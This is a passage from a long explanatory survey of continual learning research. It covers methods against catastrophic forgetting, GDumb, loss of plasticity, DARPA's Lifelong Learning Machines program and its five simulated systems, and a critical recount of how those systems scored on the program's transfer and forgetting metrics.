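Learning without Forgetting uses the current task's images for replay, labeling them with the old network's answers. iCaRL stores real images from earlier tasks, replays them during training, and classifies new images by comparing them with the stored ones.

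A score of 20% in the last column means that the network has forgotten almost everything. It classifies the final pair correctly and labels every other digit an 8 or a 9. EWC does no better than ordinary training because the network is never trained on a 0 and a 9 in the same round, so it never learns to tell them apart. In the last round every image is an 8 or a 9, so the network can reduce its error by making the other eight answers less likely for every image. EWC protects the weights that helped distinguish 0 from 1, but this doesn't teach the network to tell 0 from 9. Replay works because it trains the network on old and new digits together.

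The first column is a weak test because ordinary training scores 87% with no protection against forgetting, and every method looks close to perfect. It is as if a colleague told the receptionist "this is an insurance question" before every call. Some jobs come with such clear labels, but an assistant that needs them for everything would leave much of the work to its user.

EWC's good score in the first column also depended on careful tuning of $\lambda$. The best values were several orders of magnitude larger than the ones other researchers usually tried, which explains why some of them had reported that EWC failed even with labels. A researcher can rerun the whole sequence of tasks with different settings and pick the best, but a deployed system goes through the sequence only once.

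Average scores can also hide forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network with 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network with the reverse. Backward transfer is more informative but can still hide changes in behavior. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating self-driving software, updates to one driving program changed the outcome in 26–29% of the scenarios they were not meant to affect, turning successes into failures or failures into successes. The overall success rate on those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

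### GDumb

In 2020, Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania published a method that made much of this work look unnecessary. They called it GDumb, for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". *FETCH* (2024) describes how it works:

1. The system has a memory with a fixed number of slots, and fills them with examples as they arrive.
2. When the memory is full and a new category appears, the system makes room by deleting examples from whichever category has the most. This keeps the categories balanced.
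3. After each task, it discards the network and trains a new one from scratch, using only the examples in memory.

GDumb does not try to keep what the network has learned. Its designers offered it as a simple baseline, but according to *FETCH* it outperformed many earlier methods, and *Smaller Is Better* (2021) describes its performance as state of the art. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) summarizes the argument that a baseline trained only on the latest memory can fully match the performance of continual learning methods, so doing well on these tests did not require preventing the network from forgetting past examples. It also reports that in tests where a network sees each example only once, features computed from the raw pixels by a random formula consistently worked better than the features that continual learning methods learned.

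A specialized method keeps its trained network, which should give it an advantage over a method that trains from scratch. If GDumb, which trains from scratch on a balanced sample of the data, still performs better, the old weights must have added very little beyond what that sample could supply. I would not conclude from this that GDumb solves the problem.

It learns its hundredth task no faster than its first, because each new network is trained from scratch. Its memory also holds fewer examples of each category as the number of categories grows. A memory of 2,000 examples can hold 200 for each of ten categories, but only two for each of a thousand.

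The specialized methods still have a use where raw data can't be kept. GDumb has to store raw data, and *FETCH* notes that privacy rules and licenses sometimes forbid this. A hospital that must delete patients' scans can't use GDumb, but it could use EWC, which keeps only weights and estimates of their importance.

Most benchmarks that allow storage let a method keep only a small number of examples, although disks are cheap and the computation for retraining usually costs more. Van de Ven and colleagues cite later work by Prabhu and others that questions this restriction. They also cite Eli Verwimp and colleagues, who argue that researchers should look for the best trade-off between performance and resources, which differs from one problem to another. By that standard, a method that stores everything and retrains with little computation could beat one that stores nothing.

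The tests are also unrealistic because each task usually appears once and never returns. Van de Ven and colleagues say it is unclear how many methods would benefit if tasks did return. A receptionist's old duties come back all the time, which provides replay without any special method. Methods that look necessary when tasks never repeat may matter less in such a job.

### Loss of plasticity

In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *Nature* that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things. Research on forgetting had assumed that networks kept this ability.

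Dohare and colleagues built a sequence of thousands of small tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two categories apart and was tested on new photographs of them before moving on to another pair. They never tested it on old pairs, so forgetting could not lower its score. Its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a linear network, the simplest kind. They found the same decline with many settings, and also in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant had to keep walking as the friction of the floor changed.

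Some units in the network go "dead", meaning they output zero for every input. Training can't revive them, because small changes to their weights don't affect the error. Other weights grow very large, and the units become more alike, which leaves the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to each step of ordinary training:

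1. The algorithm keeps a running score for every hidden unit, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. It replaces a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units gets one replacement every ten steps.
3. Each replacement starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's answers at first.
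4. The algorithm leaves new units alone for a while, since they would otherwise score lowest and be the first to go.

A network trained this way kept its ability to learn over the whole stream. Dohare and colleagues concluded that a network needs new randomness throughout training, which ordinary training provides only when it sets the starting weights.

Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting and could make it worse. It replaces units that the network currently uses little, and these can include units that mattered only for an old task. EWC has the opposite weakness, because holding weights in place leaves less room to learn. A lifelong learner would need to keep old skills and stay able to learn new ones. The study also shows that a five-task test would miss a decline that takes hundreds of tasks to develop.

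### Evidence from factories

Manufacturing is one of the few areas where researchers have tried these methods on real industrial data. Fault detection models there have to adapt as products and machines change. *Regularization-based Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Discrete Manufacturing* (2021) trained a fault detector on twenty random sequences of five products. A later version of EWC, which uses a single combined penalty, did best. The original adds a penalty for every task, so its computing requirements grow over time. Two other methods did about as well as training with no protection against forgetting.

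Storage was the obstacle to replay at Bosch, the German engineering company. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) explain that manufacturers often can't keep old data for retraining because of its volume, company rules or the limits of their systems. Their method, ReCL, recovers approximate old data from the network. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes the two steps. Training tends to push a network's weights toward a state that depends in a known way on the examples it learned from. ReCL first adjusts random inputs until they would account for the weights, which makes them resemble the old examples. It then mixes them with the new data and trains as usual.

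Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on public image collections, on data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch, and on a stream of data from the company's machines. They report large gains in all of these tests, including when they added ReCL to existing methods. Bosch's data is a much better test than handwritten digits, but the results don't show that Bosch's factories rely on ReCL. The method may also not help a company that is legally required to delete its records, because it may not be allowed to reconstruct them.

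*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting defective parts in factories, found that performance depends on the order in which products arrive as well as on the detector. It warns that public datasets only partly reflect the variation on real production lines, and that a system that keeps learning can accumulate errors if nobody monitors the changes.

All of these systems learn narrowly. A maintenance model that adapts to a new machine still only predicts when machines need maintenance. Engineers usually decide what counts as a task, supply the examples and start the training. These methods therefore address one part of what Thrun and Ring wanted, which is keeping a skill while learning a closely related one. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program, which helped fund van de Ven and Tolias's comparison, went further and paid teams to combine several of the methods in one system.

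## DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program: aims and systems, 2017–2022

DARPA announced the Lifelong Learning Machines program, or L2M, on March 16, 2017. Its manager, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, complained that engineers who wanted a machine learning system to handle new kinds of situations had to take it out of service and retrain it. L2M aimed to build systems that would learn "on the fly". In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), Siegelmann said that the four-year program "calls for a new computing paradigm". The main example was a driverless car that became safer by learning from its accidents and blind spots, within limits it could not override.

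The call for proposals followed in April. According to FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations*, it excluded research that would bring only "incremental improvements to the existing state of practice". DARPA had in mind military uses such as supply chains and image recognition, where nobody can specify every detail in advance and retraining a system might disrupt a mission.

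DARPA's ambition was large, but it was more careful about what it promised to deliver. It described the goal as foundations for systems that "might someday" learn as living things do. It promised no product that anyone could check the program against, and the announcement set no test like the yearly exam for CALO.

### Five capabilities

Siegelmann's July 2018 slides, *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, list what such a system should be able to do:

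1. Continual learning. The system learns while it runs, from data whose make-up changes.
2. Adaptation. It applies old skills to new situations without forgetting earlier tasks.
3. Goal-driven perception. Its current mission determines which inputs it picks out.
4. Selective plasticity. It balances stability against plasticity and can tell when to learn.
5. Safety and monitoring. Its behavior stays correct even though the system keeps changing.

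Siegelmann gave two examples: a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them, and a plane that learns to fly more efficiently and safely. Both machines improve in the real world at a job they already have, without having to learn an unrelated one. The program instead ended up testing systems on several different tasks in a simulator.

Siegelmann also had a theory about why existing machines fell short. An ordinary computer, which theorists model as a Turing machine, changes its output when its input changes, while a "super-Turing" machine also changes its program. Siegelmann thought that brains do both and that L2M systems should too. But an ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites a neural network's weights after every input, so learning during use doesn't require a new kind of machine. The stronger mathematical claim, that super-Turing machines can compute things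 no ordinary computer can, depends on features such as infinitely precise analog values. L2M's five main systems were all software that ran on ordinary computers.

### Why biology, and who was paid

DARPA divided the program into two technical areas. Teams in the first built complete learning systems, along with ways to monitor them, limit how far they could adapt and intervene if necessary. Teams in the second studied how living things learn and tried to turn their findings into algorithms. Siegelmann justified the second area by arguing that life has had billions of years to develop ways of learning from experience. In its call for proposals, DARPA also sought ideas from simpler animals and even organisms without brains, because their behavior is remarkable given how simple they are.

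DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) named some of the first teams. The University of California, Irvine, would study how two brain regions, the hippocampus and the cortex, share the work of memory. Tufts University would study how salamanders regenerate, hoping to build robots that can change their own structure. The University of Wyoming would work on reassembling stored memories to suit a new context.

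A Columbia University team had already produced a neural network that could reproduce itself, which is hard because the network's weights change as it learns them. DARPA presented this as an early result of the program. The work is ingenious, but it does not show that a network can learn a second task.

DARPA does not seem to have published a total budget for Lifelong Learning Machines. Its program page, *L2M*, gives no figure. By March 2019 the program was supporting 30 groups through grants and contracts of different lengths and sizes, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019).

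Teledyne Scientific, a research company, turned some of the biology into working software. Its system, Uncertainty-Modulated Learning, was inspired by acetylcholine, a chemical that seems to signal uncertainty in the brain and regulate how readily connections change. The system compares what it expects with what it observes. When the mismatch is small, it makes lasting adjustments to what it knows, and when the mismatch is large, it reconfigures itself and looks at the input again. When the mismatch is very large, it protects its existing knowledge and learns the new thing separately, from a single example. Baker and colleagues note that the system needs good features from a network already trained on a large image collection, and that it can tell tasks apart only if their surroundings differ enough.

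Argonne National Laboratory modeled its designs on insects. A bee has about a million neurons, runs on roughly a milliwatt, and can learn to navigate to several places miles from its hive. Argonne wanted sensors that could learn on the spot with similarly few resources, for example inside a nuclear reactor. One of its designs learned to distinguish types of radio signal, and the team estimated that the processing part would need only 2,000 to 5,000 transistors.

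### Five systems in five simulators

The second phase concentrated on complete systems, and a new manager, Ted Senator, was running the program by October 2021. Most of the remaining work came together in five "system groups", each of which combined components from several institutions. Every group worked in a different simulator:

| Lead organization | Simulator | What the system had to learn |
|---|---|---|
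| University of Pennsylvania | AI Habitat, with interiors scanned from real buildings | Find a chair, sink or other object in a home, and tell similar objects apart |
| Teledyne Scientific | AirSim, a drone simulator | Recognize emergency vehicles and traffic equipment at different times of day |
| HRL Laboratories, a research company in California | CARLA, a driving simulator | Drive a car or motorcycle through traffic to a destination |
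| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer, an open landscape | Find targets, get around obstacles, and collect objects while avoiding hazards |
| SRI International | StarCraft II, a strategy game | Win small battles and collect minerals |

Pennsylvania's system was the most modular, because the team could switch optional components on and off to see what each one did. Argonne also built its own simpler environment, Roundworld, to see how the same algorithm behaved with fewer kinds of object and plainer images.

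### SRI's wake-and-sleep learner

SRI's system shows how such a learner can work without being told which task it faces. SRI used three small scenarios in StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources and command armies. Two were battles and one was a mineral hunt, and each had a harder variant, such as enemies on both sides or fog that hid part of the map. The learner played them one after another, with no signal when the scenario changed.

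The system has two networks that choose actions. The wake network learns the current task quickly, and the sleep network slowly builds up skills from all of them. Sur, Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy*, describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. The wake network plays the current scenario and learns from its rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no protection against forgetting.
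2. At first the system often uses the sleep network's choice of action instead of the wake network's. The chance of this starts above 80% and falls below 20% by halfway through the learning period. In the very first period there is no advice, because the sleep network hasn't learned anything.
3. The system records what it saw and how strongly the wake network favored each action.
4. A detector compares recent observations with earlier ones. If they differ enough, the system goes to sleep.
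5. During sleep, a second kind of network, a generator, produces imitation observations from earlier tasks. The sleep network labels each one with the actions it already prefers.
6. The sleep network then trains on the real and imitation records together, and the generator learns to reproduce both kinds of observation.

The training set for sleep is

$$B_S = B \cup \{(o, \pi_s(o)) : o \sim g_s\}$$

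where $B$ holds the recent records, $g_s$ is the generator and $\pi_s(o)$ is the sleep network's current answer to the imitation observation $o$. The sleep network copies the wake network on the new task and its own earlier self on the old ones. This is generative replay, as in van de Ven and Tolias's comparison, with the network's own habits in place of correct answers.

A team at American University developed the detector, which uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set of observations into another. Suppose each observation were the number of enemies in view. If the earlier counts were 2, 3 and 4 and the recent ones are 7, 8 and 9, every count has to move by 5, so the distance is 5. If the recent counts are 3, 4 and 5, the distance is 1. With a threshold of 3, the system would sleep in the first case and keep playing in the second. A detector like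 this could miss a change of goal that left the screen looking the same.

SRI called the broader idea the Eigentask framework. An eigentask is a reusable skill with three parts: a generator that can imitate the situations the skill came from, a function $\tau$ that scores from 0 to 1 how well the skill fits the current situation, and a policy that chooses actions. In an example from SRI's slides, a new battle scores 0.9 for a combat skill and 0.1 for a collecting skill, so the system starts mainly from the combat skill. This is close to Ring's 1994 goal of an agent that reuses skills to learn other skills.

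SRI's partners supplied most of the other components. A team at the Rochester Institute of Technology built one that compressed stored experience, and Georgia Tech contributed a way to learn useful features from the images without labels. In October 2021, SRI had good early results from combining pairs of components and was still working on the rest.

SRI also told a DARPA workshop that its framework allowed learning in the field "without any data storage", which is a little too strong. Sur and colleagues used stored examples as well as generated ones in their experiments. They found that the system could still drift away from its old skills when the generator imitated compressed features instead of full observations, and that keeping some real examples helped.

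### STELLAR, a driver with 11 added parts

HRL's lead researcher, Praveen Pilly, objected to how companies update self-driving cars. Pilly's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2019) describes how a car logs anything surprising and sends the data to the cloud, and how engineers then retrain the software, retest all its core abilities and send out an update several weeks later. Pilly wanted the car to do this itself, paying attention while driving and "dreaming" when parked.

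HRL's system was STELLAR, the Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture. Its core is a fairly standard reinforcement-learning agent. Twenty times a second, it receives a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and compresses it to 64 numbers. One part of the network uses these to choose an action, and another estimates how much reward will follow. The agent gains reward for getting closer to its destination and speeding up in the assigned lane. It loses reward for moving away, slowing down or hitting something, and any collision ends the attempt.

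HRL and its partners added 11 components to this core, which HRL listed in its slides for DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021):

| Purpose | Components | Built by |
|---|---|---|
| Keep old skills | Two versions of a method that protects important weights, and a model of how brain connections become harder to change | HRL, Johns Hopkins, Baylor |
| Improve at old tasks and start ahead on variants of them | A "world model" that predicts what comes next, and a network that picks skills to suit the context | HRL, University of Texas |
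| Recover an old skill quickly when its task returns | A mechanism that shifts attention to the relevant inputs | UC Irvine |
| Adapt quickly to new tasks | Two networks whose connections can change while they run | Loughborough University |
| Adapt safely | Built-in reflexes and learned "instincts" | Inria, IT University of Copenhagen |
| Make room for more tasks | Neurogenesis, which adds units to the network | HRL |

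HRL set up the reflexes and instincts before the agent's simulated working life began. If a situation looked dangerous, a reflex could override the agent's chosen action. Like the generator in SRI's system, STELLAR's world model produced imagined past experience, which the agent mixed with recent experience in training. HRL had tested this idea in 2019 with a network trained on six Atari games in a row. With replay, the network's error in predicting the next frame of an old game rose by less than 2%, compared with 134% without it. But the network only predicted frames, which is easier than playing the games.

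HRL's diagram of the full system also shows a task label among the inputs, next to the route planner's commands. SRI's learner received no such label. A car can easily detect whether it is raining, so this kind of label may take little effort to supply on the road, but it makes the learning problem easier.

Nobody has shown that STELLAR needed all 11 components. Baker and colleagues write that working out what each one contributes would take considerable analysis, and their paper varies only the strength of one weight-protection method. STELLAR is good evidence that many lifelong-learning methods can run together, but weaker evidence about which of them matter.

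### What the breakthroughs were

In March 2019 DARPA publicized an early demonstration on real hardware, a small robotic limb pulled by artificial tendons that Francisco Valero-Cuevas and colleagues had built at the University of Southern California. The limb made random movements for five minutes, learned from them how its own body behaved, and then taught itself a walking task. It could also recover its balance after a disturbance. The approach is similar to Thrun's use of action models on Xavier in the 1990s, but the limb learned its model faster and was much harder to control. The demonstration shows quick learning from little experience, but it involved only one task, so it doesn't address forgetting.

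Siegelmann took it as a sign of a much larger change. She predicted that the fixed methods of the time "will quickly give way to systems capable of learning in the field", and that self-driving cars using L2M technology would become safer than human drivers. She gave no date, but the shift to learning in the field did not come quickly. More than seven years later, developers still freeze most of the models they deploy, including large language models.

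Teledyne's claims were just as strong. Its final report, *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), twice uses the phrase "significant breakthrough", once for showing that an "embodied agent" could teach itself. The agent, a drone in the AirSim simulator, had learned to recognize sedans from the ground but failed to recognize them from the air. It learned the aerial view, then did the same with vans, and could still recognize the sedans. It gave each unfamiliar object that seemed interesting its own label, and a human operator then told it that the objects belonged together. In a later demonstration, it learned to climb over obstacles such as traffic lights.

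The drone did learn in sequence from its own experience, with little human help and without losing what it knew. The report also describes the algorithm as having "virtually unlimited capacity to learn new information", but the program's formal tests of Teledyne's system can't support that claim, because they used two groups of objects with two or three kinds in each.

Teledyne got closer to practical use outside the simulator. In a test of sorting recyclable waste into 27 categories, its classifier was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a standard network. In October 2021, Teledyne was also testing an object-recognition system on the SkyRaider drone. The recycling results show that the method can classify many categories well, but not that it would keep improving in a sorting plant.

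### From snowy roads to six driving tasks

By the second phase, HRL's version of the car that learns to drive on snow was an agent that learned six combinations of conditions in CARLA:

- a car in the correct lane at dusk, in clear weather or rain
- a motorcycle in the correct lane at night, in clear weather or rain
- a motorcycle in the opposite lane at midday, in clear weather or rain

These tasks are harder than they sound. The motorcycle handled differently from the car, and its camera pointed 45 degrees to one side. Driving in the opposite lane also matters in practice, since Pilly's 2019 slides give a detour into oncoming traffic as an example of the kind of surprise that defeats a self-driving car. But the six tasks were simulated, the engineers chose their conditions in advance, and none involved snow, so they were far from what a car encounters on real roads over several winters.

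The other groups' tests were similarly small. SRI used three tasks with two versions of each, and four of the six versions involved combat, which made transfer between them likely.

The stated aims also became more modest. DARPA had asked for a new computing paradigm in 2017, but Baker and colleagues mention only fundamental advances in algorithms, and their three conditions for a lifelong learner replaced Siegelmann's five capabilities. None of the five measures the program ended up using covers safety, the fifth of those capabilities. HRL's slides list a measure for safe adaptation, called "learn burn", but their results omit it. The gap is significant because a machine that changes its own behavior in use is riskier than a frozen one, and DARPA had asked from the start for limits that the system could not override.

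The use of simulators was consistent with the call for proposals, which had allowed demonstrations in software alone. An agent that learns from collisions can't practice on public roads, and researchers who want reliable averages need to run an agent through the same tasks dozens of times, in different orders, which is only practical in simulation. The program did retreat in scope, however. The original idea was a machine that improves through use, but the systems the program evaluated learned a short list of tasks their designers had prepared. In this they were closer to Thrun's photograph experiments than to the Army's report-writing tool, which learned from officers in Iraq.

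### After the program

Teledyne's contract ran from March 2018 to March 2022, and DARPA now lists the program as complete. The program produced published algorithms and a shared set of measures, with free software to calculate them. By late 2021, the contractors had yet to achieve most of the practical uses they hoped for. SRI was looking for partners in surveillance and in command and control, and wanted to move from StarCraft to OneSAF, a military simulator. In its final report, Teledyne recommended adding its methods to existing AI systems and doing more research into learning in highly complex environments.

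DARPA had already started a smaller successor, Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), in June 2021. It funded research on groups of agents that share what they learn, with awards of up to $1 million per proposal, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021). In *Program aims to develop lifelong learning agents that share knowledge* (2021), the aircraft company Aurora Flight Sciences described its work as designing such agents for limited communications and hardware. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt engineer leads DARPA project to enable AI machines* (2021) reported a $1 million award to a team led by Soheil Kolouri, who had also worked on STELLAR's weight-protection method.

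## How the DARPA systems scored on the program's own tests

DARPA's five system groups worked in five different simulators, where success could mean finding a sink, winning a battle or reaching a destination without a crash. The program therefore needed measures of progress that did not depend on the task. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the tests, developed five with the teams. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) defines them, and Baker and colleagues report the scores.

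The laboratory based the measures on its three conditions for lifelong learning. Performance maintenance shows whether a system keeps learning without losing old skills. Forward and backward transfer show whether learning one task helps the system with others. Two comparisons with a single-task expert indirectly measure the third condition, that a system can keep learning for a long time with limited resources.

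### How a test worked

Each run of a test is called a "lifetime". It begins after any pre-deployment training and alternates between learning blocks and evaluation blocks. In a learning block, the system practices one version of one task, sometimes many thousands of times. In an evaluation block, the testers freeze its weights and try it on every task, including those it has not practiced yet.

The order of practice can change the result, so the laboratory used two main arrangements. In a condensed lifetime, each version of a task appears once, in a block long enough to master it. In a dispersed lifetime, the system goes through all the tasks three times, in a different random order each time, with blocks about a third as long, so the total practice is the same. For the receptionist, a condensed lifetime would be a month of bookings, then a month of insurance forms. A dispersed one would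 switch between them every ten days or so, which is closer to most real jobs.

Reinforcement learning can give very different results from one run to the next, so a single lifetime is weak evidence. The laboratory recommended at least 11 lifetimes, the number needed to detect an error of one standard deviation with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, since $(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \approx 10.5$. Baker and colleagues think 11 is probably too few. HRL ran 33 condensed and 30 dispersed lifetimes of its driving agent.

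The teams also trained single-task experts. HRL gave its experts the same design and starting state as its lifelong learner and trained ten for each task. If a lifelong learner can't match such experts, a user might do better with several separate experts.

### The five metrics

Raw scores on different tasks are not comparable, because the score might reach 200 in a StarCraft task about collecting resources and 10 in one about defeating enemies. New and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing each task's scores, trimming the extremes and rescaling the rest to between 1 and 101.

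Suppose a system learns task A and then task B, and the testers examine it on both tasks three times:

| When the testers examined it | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 10 | 10 |
| After learning A | 80 | 20 |
| After learning B | 60 | 70 |

Performance maintenance (PM) is the average difference between a task's score in later tests and its score just after the system last practiced it. Tests that come straight after practice on that task don't count. Here only task A has a later test, so

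$$PM = 60 - 80 = -20$$

The threshold is zero. A negative score means forgetting, and a positive one means the system got better at a task while working on something else.

Backward transfer (BT) compares an old task's score just before and just after the system learns a new one:

$$BT_{B \to A} = \frac{\text{score on A after learning B}}{\text{score on A before learning B}} = \frac{60}{80} = 0.75$$

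Forward transfer (FT) does the same for a task the system has not yet practiced:

$$FT_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{score on B after learning A}}{\text{score on B before learning A}} = \frac{20}{10} = 2$$

Both have a threshold of 1. Backward transfer and performance maintenance overlap, but maintenance also covers losses that build up over several later tasks.

The other two metrics compare learning curves. Relative performance (RP) is the system's total score while practicing a task, divided by a single-task expert's total over the same amount of practice. If the system averaged 54 points while practicing task B and the expert averaged 45, then $RP = 54/45 = 1.2$.

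Sample efficiency (SE) looks at the highest point of each smoothed curve and how long it took to get there:

$$SE = \frac{V_{\text{system}}}{V_{\text{expert}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{expert}}}{N_{\text{system}}}$$

where $V$ is the best score and $N$ is the number of attempts before reaching it. Suppose the system peaked at 70 after 500 attempts, and the expert at 80 after 1,000. Then $SE = 0.875 \times 2 = 1.75$, although the expert ended up better at the task. Both metrics have a threshold of 1.

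The transfer scores are easy to misread. In the example, a gain of 10 points on task B produced a forward transfer of 2. If B had started at 1 and risen to 11, the same gain would have produced 11. New and colleagues warn that the transfer scores depend heavily on where a task starts, and they set the bottom of the scale at 1 because a starting score of zero would make the ratio meaningless. They preferred a different formula,

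$$\text{Contrast}(a,b) = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the later score and $b$ the earlier one. It gives 0.33 for a rise from 10 to 20 and 0.83 for a rise from 1 to 11, and for positive scores it can never exceed 1. Baker and colleagues reported ratios anyway because they are easier to interpret.

### The scores

The table gives the average for each of the 18 configurations that Baker and colleagues tested. Some are successive versions of one system, and others had a part removed or weakened as an experiment.

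| System and configuration | PM (threshold 0) | FT (1) | BT (1) | RP (1) | SE (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, object search, first version | −60.1 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Pennsylvania, object search, second version | −14.0 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| Pennsylvania, object search, third version | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Pennsylvania, object recognition, factorized | −0.44 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
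| Pennsylvania, object recognition, meta-learned | −20.81 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
| Teledyne, full system | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Teledyne, one component removed | 1.68 | 10.47 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2.33 |
| HRL, condensed | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| HRL, dispersed | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
| HRL, dispersed, weaker protection | 0.26 | 9.52 | 1.27 | 2.07 | 3.23 |
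| Argonne, L2Explorer | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Argonne, Roundworld | 15 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| SRI, condensed, first version | −3.70 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 12.22 |
| SRI, condensed, second version | −5.68 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 19.37 |
| SRI, condensed, third version | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| SRI, alternating, first version | −7.44 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 4.74 |
| SRI, alternating, second version | −8.82 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.11 |
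| SRI, alternating, third version | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

Pennsylvania's search robot improved the most. The first version, which earned extra reward for exploring, lost an average of 60 points on its old tasks, which is catastrophic forgetting. The team then switched to a method that builds each task's behavior from shared parts, and the loss shrank to 14 points. After more tuning, the third version gained 4.4 points, though its results varied so much between lifetimes that the true average could easily be zero.

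The robot's relative performance was 0.75, 0.75 and then 0.88, so it never matched the specialists, which were robots trained on a single search task with the same amount of practice. The method had compared well with specialists in earlier work, and the team suspects that realistic homes made the tasks harder. Judging by its statistics, the first version also ran for only four lifetimes, rather than the recommended 11.

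Teledyne's drone system met all five thresholds, two of them narrowly, with a backward transfer of 1.00 after rounding and a relative performance of 1.03. Its test was also among the easiest, with only a few kinds of object to recognize. Its high forward transfer of 11.69 could reflect an impressive rise from 8 to about 94 on the 101-point scale, or only a rise from 1 to about 12.

HRL's driving agent met four of the five thresholds in both condensed and dispersed lifetimes, missing only performance maintenance. Its average loss was a quarter of a point in condensed lifetimes, too small to distinguish from zero, and 2.2 points in dispersed lifetimes, a real but mild decline. During training, the agent also earned about twice as much reward as its single-task experts (2.49 times as much in condensed lifetimes and 1.85 in dispersed), the best evidence in the program that learning several tasks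 can beat learning one. Baker and colleagues write that every score was lower in the dispersed lifetimes, but their figures show slightly higher forward transfer there.

Argonne ran one learning algorithm in two test environments. In Roundworld, the simpler one, it met all five thresholds, gaining 15 points on old tasks and doing five times as well as its experts. In L2Explorer it lost 4 points on old tasks, and its lead over the experts was too small and variable to be reliable. The same algorithm can therefore pass or fail depending on the environment, so the table can't show which team had the best method.

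SRI's StarCraft learner forgot in every version, losing an average of 3 to 6 points in condensed lifetimes and 6 to 9 when it alternated between pairs of tasks. An ordinary learner that SRI tested, with no protection against forgetting, lost 3.4 points in condensed lifetimes, less than the 5.7 points SRI's second version lost, though it did worse in the alternating order. Letting the system detect a change of task and "sleep" then, instead of on a fixed schedule, cut the loss from 5.7 points to 0.5. The margins of error are wide, but SRI saw a similar improvement in both orders.

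SRI's sample efficiency score is hard to believe. The first version of its system scored 12.22, which makes it look about twelve times as efficient as its experts, yet it earned 9% less reward than they did in the condensed lifetimes. The formula depends on when a learning curve peaks. On a noisy, nearly flat curve, the peak can come almost anywhere, and one that comes early by chance looks like fast learning. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when a system has stopped improving. They consider relative performance, which uses the whole curve, their most robust measure.

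### How many thresholds the systems met

Baker and colleagues count a threshold as met when the average is significantly above it in a statistical test. By that standard, the systems met the threshold for performance maintenance in 3 of the 18 configurations and for forward transfer in 13. The journal version of the paper, in *Neural Networks*, gives two different totals for thresholds met or exceeded, 52 of 90 in the main text and 45 of 85 in the caption of the table that lists the tests.

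The table of tests is also misleading for Pennsylvania. It gives a p-value of about 0.006 for the first search robot's performance maintenance, which by the table's description should mean that the score was significantly above zero, but the score was −60.1. Pennsylvania's p-values seem to show how clearly each average differed from the threshold in either direction, so a very small one can mean a clear failure. The averages and the signs of the test statistics in the appendix show whether a score was above or below the threshold.

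Recounting the tests with the signs taken into account gives 49 of 90:

| Metric | Significantly above threshold | Average at or above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | 3 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Forward transfer | 13 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Backward transfer | 9 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Relative performance | 10 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Sample efficiency | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Total | 49 of 90 | 62 of 90 |

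The recount matches the published figures for maintenance and forward transfer. The caption may date from a draft with 17 configurations, since leaving out any one of HRL's three configurations, each of which met four thresholds, gives its total of 45 of 85. Whichever total is right, the systems met somewhat more than half of the thresholds. The total includes abandoned prototypes, so it slightly understates how well the final systems did.

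Baker and colleagues defend the low pass rate by saying that their standard, "perfect transfer between tasks and perfect memory", could penalize a system too heavily. This is a fair defense of the maintenance scores. HRL's agent lost a quarter of a point in its condensed lifetimes, which would be acceptable in practice, but it failed the same test as a robot that lost 60 points.

The defense doesn't work for forward transfer. A system passes that test if practice on one task raises its score on another by any amount, which is easy when the second score starts near the bottom of the scale. Scores on old skills start near the top, with little room to improve and a lot to decline. The difference between 3 passes and 13 is therefore partly due to where the thresholds were set.

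### Keeping against learning

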